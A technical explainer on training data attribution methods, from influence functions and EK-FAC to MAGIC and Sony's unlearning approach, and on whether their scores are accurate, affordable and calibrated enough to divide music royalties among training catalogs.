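Earlier studies had found that gradient-based methods were bad at predicting the effect of removing a single training item. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is noise. They trained a small neural network to predict the strength of concrete, then removed one training example at a time and retrained. They predicted the effect of each removal by taking derivatives through the whole training run. In single runs, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to 0. It rose as they averaged over more random seeds, and approached 0.9 with hundreds of them.

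This takes so many runs because the effect of removing one song can be small compared with the variation between seeds. Suppose removing the song changes a track's log-likelihood by δ on average, and the log-likelihood varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. With R independent runs with the song and R without it, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/R). For the effect to be twice its standard error, R has to be 8σ²/δ². If δ is one hundredth of σ, that is 80,000 runs with the song and 80,000 without it.

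These results support the idea that single works have real effects, but they are less helpful to a songwriter who wants to check a payment. The experiment used a tiny network, and the effect of one item was visible only in the average over many models, whereas customers use just one model.

The average may also miss changes in how much outputs vary between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random groups of training examples twice, by how much each group changed the average output and by how much it changed the output's variance between runs. Only about a tenth of the groups in the top 10% of one ranking were also in the top 10% of the other. If a catalog made a model's outputs more consistent between runs without changing their average, the usual LDS wouldn't measure that effect.

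Li and colleagues tested single removals on a language model, which took 2,550 training runs. They took 1,024 short text sequences from a corpus of 232,585 and chose 50 of the 1,024 at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2-small once on all 1,024 sequences and once without each of the 50, or 51 runs per seed. To reduce noise, all runs with the same seed started from the same parameters and used the same batches, apart from the missing sequence.

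They then compared the measured effects on 487 other texts with the predictions of two gradient-based methods, LoRIF and the earlier LoGRA. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. So even after averaging over 50 seeds, the scores put only about 63 of every 100 pairs of removals in the right order. The experiment measured the effects of just 50 sequences, and doing the same for every sequence in the full corpus would take more than 11 million training runs.

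### Models too large to retrain

Only a few companies can afford to train a large commercial model even once. Lin and colleagues point out that training a single diffusion model can take hundreds of GPU-days. If one run takes 200 GPU-days and the time is proportional to the amount of data, a standard test with 100 half-size subsets and five seeds for each would take 50,000 GPU-days. Vary and colleagues' corrections might reduce this to between 10,000 and 25,000, which is still far more than most royalty pools could pay for. Several other tests take less compute, but each addresses an easier question.

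Li and colleagues dropped the LDS for language models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Instead, they took the training examples with the highest scores for a given text, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much more likely the text became. On GPT-2-small, this "tail-patch" score rose and fell with the LDS for all the gradient-based methods they compared, but the method based on similar representations was an exception. The test covers only the top few examples, so it can't help a songwriter who thinks their catalog should have scored higher. It also measures the effect of training on an example again at the end, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out of training entirely.

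**Testing on a smaller model.** In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changing the training data affects small and large language models in the same way. They trained models of different sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. The datasets that led to lower losses in models with 57 million parameters mostly did the same in models with 760 million. The smaller models took 175 times less computation to train. On two tests, they were a good guide to the larger models' losses even though they did no better than guessing. Models with 40 million parameters were a poor guide on two question-answering tests.

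Khaddaj and colleagues also used attribution scores from small image classifiers to predict the behaviour of a large one. The LDS was 0.21 with scores from the large model and at worst 0.19 with scores from smaller ones, some of them 1,000 times smaller. An operator might therefore save a lot of money by testing a method on a small version of its generator. But the language experiment compared entire datasets, such as Wikipedia, which differ from each other much more than two pop catalogs do. A large generator may also memorise songs that a small one doesn't, and those songs are the most likely to be disputed.

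Lin and colleagues remove some of a trained diffusion model's parameters, then briefly fine-tune the smaller model on the works of each subset of contributors instead of retraining from scratch. They use the results to estimate Shapley values, and their estimates identified important contributors better than existing methods did in three image experiments. However, the original model was trained on the works that each subset leaves out, and brief fine-tuning may not undo their effect. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the error, but the proof assumes an unlimited number of steps and a loss function with a simpler shape than neural networks have.

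Another option is to measure only the data that the operator adds when fine-tuning an existing model. Each test is then a short run, and the results may be less noisy. Both of Vary and colleagues' language models started from a fixed pretrained model, and their noise ratios were about 9 and 18 times lower than that of the image classifier, which started from random parameters. The tasks also differed, so the starting point may not fully explain the gap. This kind of test can support payments only for the fine-tuning data.

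**Removing whole catalogs** is probably the most useful substitute for royalties, because it measures the effect of a catalog, which is the unit the operator pays. The effects of larger removals are also easier to detect. If removing forty songs has forty times the effect of removing one, the number of runs needed falls by a factor of 40², or 1,600, so the 80,000 runs in the calculation above become 50. Near-duplicates within a catalog could make its effect even larger than the sum of the songs' separate effects. Zhang and colleagues ran such tests on their 22 music catalogs.

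Li and colleagues removed groups of sequences from their full corpus and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Removing the 128 sequences with the highest LoRIF scores for a text, about 0.06% of the corpus, raised its perplexity by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 with the lowest scores reduced it by 0.07. The scores clearly contained information about influence, though the experiment covered only ten texts.

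When a removal is large, the operator also has to decide how long to train the new model. Li and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data the same, so removing a quarter of the corpus also removed a quarter of the training steps, and part of the damage came from the shorter training rather than the loss of those texts. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoided this by keeping the number of steps the same, but this repeats the remaining examples more often. The choice hardly matters for a small catalog, but it could considerably change the measured contribution of a major label that owns a third of the training set, so the contract should specify which method to use.

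Researchers can also plant documents whose effect they know in advance, but a method that finds planted documents may still do badly on ordinary ones.

### Why a good ranking is not enough for payment

The LDS tests only the order of the predictions, so it can't show whether the scores are calibrated, as a proportional payout requires. Suppose four attribution methods give these scores to catalogs W, X, Y and Z, and the operator divides $100 in proportion to them:

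| Method | Scores | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3, 1, 0 | $60 | $30 | $10 | $0 |
| 2 | 10, 2, 1, 0 | $77 | $15 | $8 | $0 |
| 3 | 10, 9, 0.5, 0 | $51 | $46 | $3 | $0 |
| 4 | 16, 13, 11, 10 | $32 | $26 | $22 | $20 |

All four methods put the six possible pairs of catalogs in the same order, so they get the same LDS on any selection of pairs. Even if that LDS were a perfect 1, the songwriter could receive anything from $32 to $77.

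Method 4 is method 1 with 10 added to every score. This doesn't change the LDS because every subset has the same number of catalogs, so every prediction rises by the same amount. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a different problem, in which some gradient-based methods rank effects well but get their scale wrong by a large factor. Dividing each score by the total cancels a factor common to all catalogs, but not an added constant, which shifts money from influential catalogs to those that contributed little.

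Lin and colleagues note that the order of the scores is what counts for finding and removing harmful training data, but that their sizes become important when the scores are used to allocate money.

An operator can get the missing information from the retrained models without training many more. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a version of the test that compares each retrained model with a model trained on all the data. Suppose the full model gives the track a log-likelihood of −900. Using the figures in the first table, removing W and X lowers it by 40 and removing Y and Z lowers it by 5, a ratio of 8 to 1. Method 1 predicts 9 to 1, and method 4 predicts 29 to 21. With enough subsets and seeds to rule out chance, a comparison like this would show that paying by method 4 gives Y and Z far too much, even though method 4's LDS is as good as method 1's.

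## Estimating influence from gradients

Most attribution methods avoid retraining by estimating a work's effect from the gradients of the finished model. They build on the influence function, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s to calculate how much one observation affects a fitted model. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

### From a small change in weight to a score

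Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N training items:

J(θ) = (1/N) × Σ L(z_i, θ)

Suppose the operator increases song i's weight in this sum by a small amount ε. The gradients of all the items cancel out at the original minimum, so the extra weight leaves a net gradient of ε × g_i, where g_i is the song's gradient. The parameters therefore move in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss on the song. As they move, the average loss on the whole training set rises more and more steeply, until the gradients cancel again at a new minimum.

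The Hessian, H, describes how steeply it rises. It is a table of second derivatives, which give the curvature of the average loss in every direction. After a small move Δ, the gradient of the average loss is HΔ, so the new balance is where HΔ = −ε × g_i. The move is therefore

Δ = −ε × H⁻¹g_i

Removing the song means setting ε to −1/N. If g_out is the gradient of the loss on a generated track, the loss on that track changes by

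influence = (1/N) × g_outᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

A positive result means the track would be less likely without the song. g_i is the direction and strength of the song's pull on the parameters. H⁻¹ converts this pull into a movement of the parameters, which is larger in directions where the curvature is low. Multiplying by g_out converts the movement into a change in the loss on the track. The factor 1/N is the same for every song, so many methods drop it.

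Anyone can check the formula on a model with one parameter. Suppose training minimises half the squared distance between the parameter and each of ten numbers, averaged over the ten. This sets the parameter to the numbers' average. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14, that number's gradient is 5 − 14 = −9. The Hessian is 1, so the estimated change from removing the number is −9/10 = −0.9. The average of the other nine numbers is 4, so the actual change is −1. The estimate is slightly off because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the number's weight to complete removal.

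### How curvature can reverse a ranking

Now take a model with two parameters and two songs, P and Q. The Hessian is diag(4, 1), so the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The output's gradient is (1, 1), song P's gradient is (2, 0) and song Q's is (0, 1).

The plain dot product of the gradients gives P a score of 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2 and Q a score of 1. The influence function first divides each part by the curvature, so P gets 2/4 = 0.5 and Q gets 1/1 = 1. P's gradient is twice as large as Q's, but the rest of the training data constrains the first parameter four times as strongly as the second, so P changes the first parameter only half as much as Q changes the second. If the two songwriters share $90 in proportion to the scores, P's owner gets $60 under the dot product and $30 under the influence function.

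In a real network, the Hessian may have zero or negative curvature in some directions, and the formula then breaks down. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a close relative whose curvature is never negative, and add a positive number λ, called damping, to each diagonal entry. In the example, the scores become 2/(4 + λ) and 1/(1 + λ):

| Damping λ | Score of P | Score of Q | P's share of $90 |
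|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | $40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | $45 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.11 | $54 |

As λ grows, the split approaches that of the plain dot product, so an operator could move money from Q to P by changing λ. A contract that bases payment on influence should fix the damping λ in advance.

### What the practical methods change

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, storing it would take about 4 million terabytes, and inverting it would be even harder. The practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid storing and inverting the full matrix.

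TracIn leaves out the Hessian and sums dot products of gradients at several saved versions of the model. This treats all directions as equally curved, which keeps the method simple but would overpay song P. TracIn also gives higher scores to items with large gradients, which is one reason why, as Han and colleagues note, a few recordings can score high for almost every output. Scaling every gradient to the same length reduces this problem but discards information about the size of each song's effect, which a proportional payout needs.

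EK-FAC keeps the Hessian but simplifies it. It ignores interactions between layers, and within each layer it builds the curvature table from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's incoming signals and one for the gradients passed back to it. A layer of GPT-2-small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its full curvature table would have 5.6 trillion entries. The two smaller tables have 10 million in total. The method assumes that the incoming signals and the returning gradients are unrelated, which is only roughly true. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to bring influence functions to large language models.

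*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASTRA, which starts with EK-FAC's answer and refines it over a few hundred steps. ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many tests, and often reached 0.6 when the researchers averaged the scores of several models. ASTRA helped most with a convolutional image classifier, a type of network for which EK-FAC needs extra assumptions. In that test, its LDS with averaged scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

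They also tested which parts of the Hessian matter, and the LDS fell when they kept only the high-curvature directions. In the low-curvature directions, the training data barely constrains the parameters, so one item can change them a lot. Simpler iterative methods converge most slowly in these directions, and stopping them early has the same effect as extra damping. In the example, stopping early would shift money from Q to P.

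TRAK compresses each gradient from millions of numbers to thousands by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It then replaces the Hessian with GᵀG + λI, where G has one compressed gradient per row and I is the identity matrix. This matrix is small enough to invert. D-TRAK adapts TRAK to diffusion models. It also takes gradients of a different function of the model's output instead of the training loss, because this worked better in tests. The theory behind the influence function doesn't justify this substitution, so the evidence for D-TRAK comes from retraining experiments.

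To compress the gradient of the GPT-2-small layer above to 36,864 numbers, TRAK would need a random matrix with 87 billion entries. LoGRA instead treats the gradient as a grid of 3,072 by 768 numbers and compresses each side separately, to 384 by 96. Its two random matrices have about 1.25 million entries in total. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), which introduced LoGRA, presents it as a possible way to credit or compensate the people who supply training data.

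Operators also have to choose which layers to use. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, fine-tuned an image generator on pictures with known subjects, styles and backgrounds. They then generated new combinations of these and checked which layers' gradients identified the right training pictures. Some layers were best at finding the source of the style, and others the source of the subject or background. An operator that saves money by using only some of the layers may therefore favour one kind of contributor over another.

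### Storage and computing costs

Methods that compress gradients calculate them once for the whole training set, store them, and compare each new output with the stored copies. EK-FAC stores much less but recalculates the training gradients for each batch of outputs. Li and colleagues compared these approaches on GPT-2-small, using about 233,000 training sequences and 487 texts to attribute. Their own method, LoRIF, can store a 384-by-96 grid in up to 77 times less space by keeping as few as 384 + 96 numbers, whose products approximate the grid. TrackStar resembles LoGRA but also normalises the gradients.

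| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large setting | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium setting | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, small setting | 0.14 | 4 GiB | 3 seconds |
| Plain dot product | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

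The times leave out the initial pass over the training data, which an operator would have to repeat for every new version of its model.

With the same storage, LoGRA, which uses curvature, has an LDS about five times that of the dot product. But it needs about 2.7 MB for each short training sequence. If a music generator needed as much for every ten seconds of audio, a three-minute song would take up 48 MB, more than the uncompressed recording. Ten million songs would need about 480 terabytes, and possibly more, because commercial generators may be much larger than GPT-2-small.

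Li and colleagues ran LoRIF on a language model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples. At its most accurate setting, it stored 1,335 GiB and took 844 seconds to attribute 1,000 texts. The test covered only fine-tuning data. An operator with many outputs to attribute would need few resources for each one, and most would go to the initial pass and storage.

### Assumptions that fail in deep networks

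The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that there is only one minimum, and that removing an item changes the model only slightly. The first two assumptions are usually false for neural networks, and the third may be false when a large catalog is removed.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measured how much each problem contributes to the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining. Three problems caused most of it. First, influence functions start from the finished model, while retraining starts from the beginning and can end at a different minimum. Second, damping keeps the estimated parameters close to their old values. Third, training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so part of the change from training further comes from the additional training and not from the missing item. Extrapolating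 from a tiny change in an item's weight and approximating the inverse Hessian caused much less of the mismatch.

Bae and colleagues trained five kinds of network to recognise handwritten digits and deleted random training examples one at a time. The rank correlation between estimated influence and the effect of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, so the estimates were almost useless as predictions of retraining. The estimates agreed much better with a quantity they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), with correlations from 0.52 to 0.99. The PBRF describes what happens if the finished model is pushed to do worse on one example, with penalties for changing its predictions on the training data or moving its parameters far.

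A contract could base payments on the PBRF, which gradient methods would estimate fairly well. But it would then pay a songwriter based on how much forgetting their song disturbs the finished model, rather than how the model would have turned out without the song. A buyer should check which of these two effects a seller's accuracy figures are measured against. For example, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of items, uses the PBRF as its reference.

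Seed noise probably lowered the correlations with retraining that Bae and colleagues found. It did so in a more recent single-removal experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues until they averaged over many seeds. But that experiment took derivatives through the whole training run, so it doesn't show that ordinary influence functions would do as well. More recent results from ASTRA suggest that a poor approximation of the inverse Hessian can matter more than Bae and colleagues found, at least when the approximation comes from EK-FAC and the test removes half the data.

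Even when a score predicts influence fairly well, the highest-scoring works may not be the ones people expect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw all the text, and the other saw all of it except the sentences containing a certain grammatical construction or fact. If only the first model learned the construction or fact, it must have learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether three gradient methods gave those sentences high scores. On average the top-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact, and the results varied with the method and the type of knowledge. So if a generated track uses a songwriter's distinctive rhythm, the highest score may go to a song without that rhythm.

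### Sony's unlearning method for music

Sony AI has tried a related approach on music. In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) trained a text-to-music diffusion model on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours of music.

Unlearning means adjusting a finished model so that it does worse on one item but keeps its other abilities. The obvious way to use it for attribution would be to unlearn each training track and measure the effect on the generated track, but this would take 115,000 rounds of unlearning. Choi and colleagues do the reverse. They unlearn the generated track once and then measure how much worse the model does on each training track:

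θ_new = θ + (1/N) × F⁻¹g_out

score of track i = L(z_i, θ_new) − L(z_i, θ)

F is the Fisher information matrix, another measure of curvature. For a small step, the score is close to (1/N) × g_iᵀF⁻¹g_out, which is the influence function with F in place of H. Swapping the two tracks doesn't change this result, because F is symmetric. To save memory, Choi and colleagues keep only the diagonal of F, which has one number for each parameter. This would lose nothing in the example of songs P and Q, where the Hessian is diagonal. In a real network, the diagonal leaves out all interactions between parameters, including those within a layer, which EK-FAC partly captures.

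To choose settings, the researchers unlearned 40 training tracks and checked whether each track came first in its own list of scores. With the best settings, all 40 did. The model pads short clips with silence up to about two minutes, so unlearning a short clip at first meant mostly unlearning silence, and the average rank of an unlearned track was about 6,616. Ignoring the silence during unlearning brought the average rank down to 1.

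This test can find such mistakes, but it's very easy to pass. A search for similar recordings would also put each track first in its own list, because each track is most similar to itself. Choi and colleagues then generated 16 new tracks and compared the unlearning scores for them with scores from four other methods that don't estimate the effect of removing a track. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.56. The unlearning scores were concentrated on a few training tracks, but we can't know whether those were the right ones without retraining.

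*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Sony AI, did use retraining, though on images. The researchers removed the training images with the highest scores for 20 generated images, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the 20 images again with the same random seeds. If the scores were good, these images should have changed more than when the researchers removed training images at random. They measured how often this held for a randomly chosen pair of images, one from each retrained model, so 0.5 means no better than chance.

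On three image datasets, the unlearning method that Choi and colleagues had adapted for music scored only 0.51 to 0.55, D-TRAK scored 0.70 to 0.75, and a new unlearning method, MUCS, scored 0.76 to 0.90. MUCS continues to train on the original data while unlearning, and measures the loss before and after unlearning with the same random noise. Without using the same noise, its score on one dataset fell by 19%.

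The old method might do better on music than on images, but these results are a strong reason not to base payments on it without a retraining test. Serrà and colleagues write that current attribution methods are not reliable and robust enough for real-world use. They also found that almost every pair of methods they tested shared at most 35% of their top-scoring items, so switching methods could change most of the people who get paid.

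Cost is another obstacle. In the music experiment, each unlearning step took about 20 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor, and scoring all the training tracks then took about five hours on eight H100s. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) estimates the cloud computing cost at about $250 per generated track, which is more than the $100 in royalties that the popular track in the earlier example earned. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day. At that price, attributing one day's tracks would cost about $22 million, even with only 115,000 training tracks to score.

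Press reports made the research sound much closer to a royalty system. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that Sony's technology could express contributions as percentages, such as 30% for the Beatles and 10% for Queen. heise online's *Sony technology identifies original songs in AI-generated music* repeated the claim, and Science Japan (2026) carried a report that songwriters and publishers would be able to use the technology to demand compensation. The reports also described a version that works without the AI developer's cooperation by comparing generated music with existing songs, which is similarity-based attribution rather than the paper's unlearning method.

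Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group's blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising* was more careful and noted that Sony had not announced a product. But it also reported that the system achieved "perfect identification" of a known training track, a result from the easy test with 40 tracks. The paper gives a score for each training track, not percentages for artists. In one chart, Choi and colleagues rescale the scores to add up to 1 to show how concentrated they are, but any list of numbers can be rescaled this way. To turn the scores into a 30% share for the Beatles, Sony would have to show that the sizes of the scores are accurate, as well as their order.

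## Computing influence through the whole training run

Influence functions start from the finished model, which is one reason they often disagree with retraining. A more direct approach traces each song's effect through the training run itself. Training is a chain of calculations, so calculus can give the derivative of the trained model's output with respect to the weight each song had in training. This derivative is called the metagradient. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes it exactly and uses it as an attribution score.

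### From the last training step back to the first

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and trains for two steps. Each step moves the parameter halfway towards a song's target value, which is 4 for song A and 8 for song B. The parameter goes from 0 to 2 and then to 5. For simplicity, take its final value as the output. MAGIC would work backwards:

1. B moved the parameter by 3 in the last step, so B's score is 3.
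2. The last step goes halfway to 8 from wherever the parameter is, so it halves any earlier difference.
3. A moved the parameter by 2 in the first step, and half of that survived, so A's score is 1.

Retraining confirms both scores, since the parameter ends at 4 without A and at 2 without B. With both songs removed, it stays at 0, a drop of 5, although the scores add up to only 4. The derivatives are exact, but they only approximate the effect of removing several songs.

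For a real model, let s_t be the state of training after step t, Δ_t the sensitivity of the output to that state, and w_i the weight of song i. The backward pass repeats two calculations for every step:

score of song i from step t = Δ_t × ∂s_t/∂w_i

Δ_(t−1) = Δ_t × ∂s_t/∂s_(t−1)

A song's total score is the sum over all steps, and one backward pass gives the scores of all the songs.

The pass needs the training state at every step, and storing every state would take too much space. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save a few states and recompute the others by repeating parts of the training. For 1,024 steps, their algorithm could store roughly 64 states and do the work of three training runs, or store 20 and do the work of eleven.

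Each repetition has to reproduce the original states, so the starting parameters, the data order and all other random choices must stay fixed. A score therefore predicts how one particular model would have turned out without a song, not how models trained on the remaining data would turn out on average. Fixing these choices also removes seed noise from the retraining test, because the retrained models differ only in their data.

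Training must also be smooth, meaning that the metagradient changes only gradually as a song's weight changes. If lowering the weight by 1% changes the output by 0.1, lowering it by 2% should change the output by about 0.2. If the second change could as easily be −5, no score can be used to predict what removing the song would do. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often gives infinite metagradients. They made training smoother for an image classifier by widening the network, scaling down its final output and rearranging some layers, which slightly reduced its accuracy.

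Language models usually train with the Adam optimizer or a variant, which divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The derivative of a square root grows without bound as its input approaches zero. When the average is 10⁻¹², the derivative is 500,000, but adding 10⁻⁶ under the root keeps it below 500. This changes the optimizer, so an operator that wants to use MAGIC has to plan for it before training begins.

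### Near-perfect predictions for small removals

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with everything else fixed. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, its LDS was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the effects, which are needed to calculate proportional payouts. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude.

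Another group, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), got similar results when they repeated one of the experiments, in which GPT-2 is fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used the free attribution library they released in *Bergson*. Across 400 retrained models, MAGIC's LDS was 0.98, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE and 0.26 for EK-FAC. SOURCE saves computation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature as constant within each.

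MAGIC's predictions get worse as more data is removed. In a later test on image classifiers, its LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. A catalog also isn't a random subset of the data, and Gunn (2026) warns in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that adding up individual scores can fail badly when many closely related works are removed. MAGIC doesn't solve the problem of the near-identical songs A and B from the earlier royalty example either.

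Gunn proposes to capture such interactions with higher-order derivatives, which describe how the effect of one song changes when others are missing. The method stores random summaries of these derivatives during training, and can later predict how removing a chosen set of works would change an output not specified in advance. Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if training meets a stability condition, but halving the error takes about four times as much computation and storage. So far, Gunn has checked the condition only in minimal experiments with a tiny language model.

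### Covering many outputs with fewer passes

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every output, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. If a music generator took 200 GPU-days to train, attributing one track would take 600 to 1,000 GPU-days. For a track that earns $100 in royalties, that compute would cost far more than the royalties themselves.

Some contracts would need far fewer passes. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of outputs returns the same weighted sum of their scores. An operator could weight each track by its revenue and get every work's total for the month from one pass. This suits a contract that adds up positive and negative scores before paying anyone, but not one that divides each track's royalty separately, because the pass doesn't show which score came from which track.

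In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) estimate the separate scores from a limited number of such sums. Suppose two catalogs score 6 and 2 on one track, and 3 and 1 on another. A backward pass on the sum of the two tracks returns 9 and 3. A forward pass through training then measures how closely each track's scores follow this 3-to-1 ratio. Both tracks match it, so the method recovers their scores exactly.

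That works because the credit for each track splits 3 to 1 between the catalogs. If the second track's scores were 1 and 3, the backward pass would return 7 and 5, and the estimates would divide both tracks' royalties 7 to 5. The second catalog would get 42% of the second track's royalty instead of 75%. More passes with different sums would correct this error.

Chen and colleagues offer two ways to choose the sums. MAGE is designed to reproduce the full set of scores, so it concentrates on the outputs that the training data influences most. SPELL gives every output equal importance. The table shows their results for 500 outputs with 1% of the data removed. An error of 0 means a method reproduced MAGIC's scores exactly, and an error of 1 means it did no better than setting every score to zero.

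| Method | Passes | LDS, images | Error, images | LDS, text | Error, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Random sums | 50 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Random sums | 100 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |

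With a tenth of the passes, SPELL achieves less than 40% of MAGIC's LDS. MAGE has the smallest errors overall, but it is inaccurate for weakly influenced outputs. In a larger image test with 1,000 outputs and 500 passes, its overall error was 0.0045, while its average error per output was 0.45. A track's royalty depends on what it earns, not on how strongly the training data influenced it, so a small overall error could hide large errors in many payments. SPELL spreads its errors more evenly, but its average error per output was larger, at 0.58. Neither method is accurate enough for a proportional payout with these numbers of passes.

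### Where the method breaks down

Most of the language-model tests so far covered only fine-tuning, but an operator that wanted to pay for all its training data would have to attribute the whole training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch in *MathaMAGICal*. Half of the text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four "families": worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and code. The models trained on problems that multiply and then add, and the test was 200 problems that add and then multiply. The main model, with 152 million parameters, learned to solve all 200.

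Attribution over a full run failed on a smaller model with 86 million parameters. As MAGIC worked backwards through training, the sensitivity it carried grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth would multiply it by more than 10⁵², but standard 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the 512-token blocks of training text had no finite score.

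Lee and colleagues then capped the sensitivity during the backward pass. This gave every block a finite score, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds, which could be chance. With just 12 retraining subsets per seed, the true correlation could be somewhat higher, but a method as accurate as MAGIC was in fine-tuning would have had a clearly higher LDS. Stronger smoothing didn't solve the problem either, because the models then failed to learn arithmetic.

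The method worked much better over short stretches of training. The researchers continued training the larger model from four saved checkpoints for 100 steps each, and computed influence over only those steps. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of these windows and 0.86 in the window where the model was beginning to solve the test problems. With the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. The results also depended on the batch size, so the method doesn't fail at a fixed number of steps.

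This fits with *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which found that errors in related methods grow with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and with the number of steps that follow the removed item. The paper didn't test MAGIC, but MAGIC relies on the same kind of approximation. Fine-tuning usually takes fewer and smaller steps, which may be why MAGIC does so well there. The paper also found that the formula must match the optimizer. On GPT-2 trained with AdamW, a formula for AdamW reached a correlation of 0.84 with retraining, and one for plain gradient descent reached 0.48.

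An operator can't cover a long run by adding up short windows, because each window measures the data's effect on the model at the end of that window, not on the model that customers use. Attribution can be very accurate within a window and still leave out important contributors. Lee and colleagues trained one model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same arithmetic training. The model trained on code solved 130 of 200 problems, and the other solved 26. Attribution over windows within the arithmetic training had an LDS above 0.99 for both models, but it gave no credit to the code that had made the difference. Similarly, the owners of a music generator's original training data could go unpaid if the operator attributes only the fine-tuning.

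### Rankings that change from run to run

Accurate scores for one run barely predicted the scores for another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the correlation between the rankings was at most 0.09. At that correlation, two runs put about 53 of every 100 pairs of blocks in the same order, compared with 50 by chance.

Patterns for whole families did recur. During the period when the larger model was learning the skill, worked examples and single facts appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks about two to three times as often as their share of the data would predict. Web text appeared less than a quarter as often as expected. When the researchers deleted one family at a time and retrained with three seeds, the model solved none of the problems without worked examples and 126 without single facts, compared with 148 after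 random deletions. Deleting code or verbal descriptions made less difference. (The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, which probably explains part of the effect.)

This is encouraging for payment by catalog, but worked examples and single facts were just as overrepresented among the most harmful blocks. Their average scores were close to zero and changed sign between windows, so a scheme that added up each family's scores could have paid the most important family nothing. Families of arithmetic problems also differ from each other much more than most pop catalogs do. To find out whether catalogs' total scores are stable, an operator would have to retrain the model without whole catalogs, on several seeds.

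### The model sold or the average model

If the operator had trained with another random seed, the songwriter's forty songs might have scored 2 instead of 6. The contract therefore has to specify whether the songwriter is paid for the songs' effect on the model the operator sold or for their average effect on the models the same data could produce.

The argument for measuring influence on the model that was sold is that customers paid for what that model generated. Gunn gives the example of a model that generates something related to an artist's work. To find out whether the work caused the resemblance, one would ask how likely this model would have been to produce that output without that artist. Other models that nobody trained seem irrelevant. Music royalties already reward luck, since a hit earns its full royalties even if it would have flopped in most other years.

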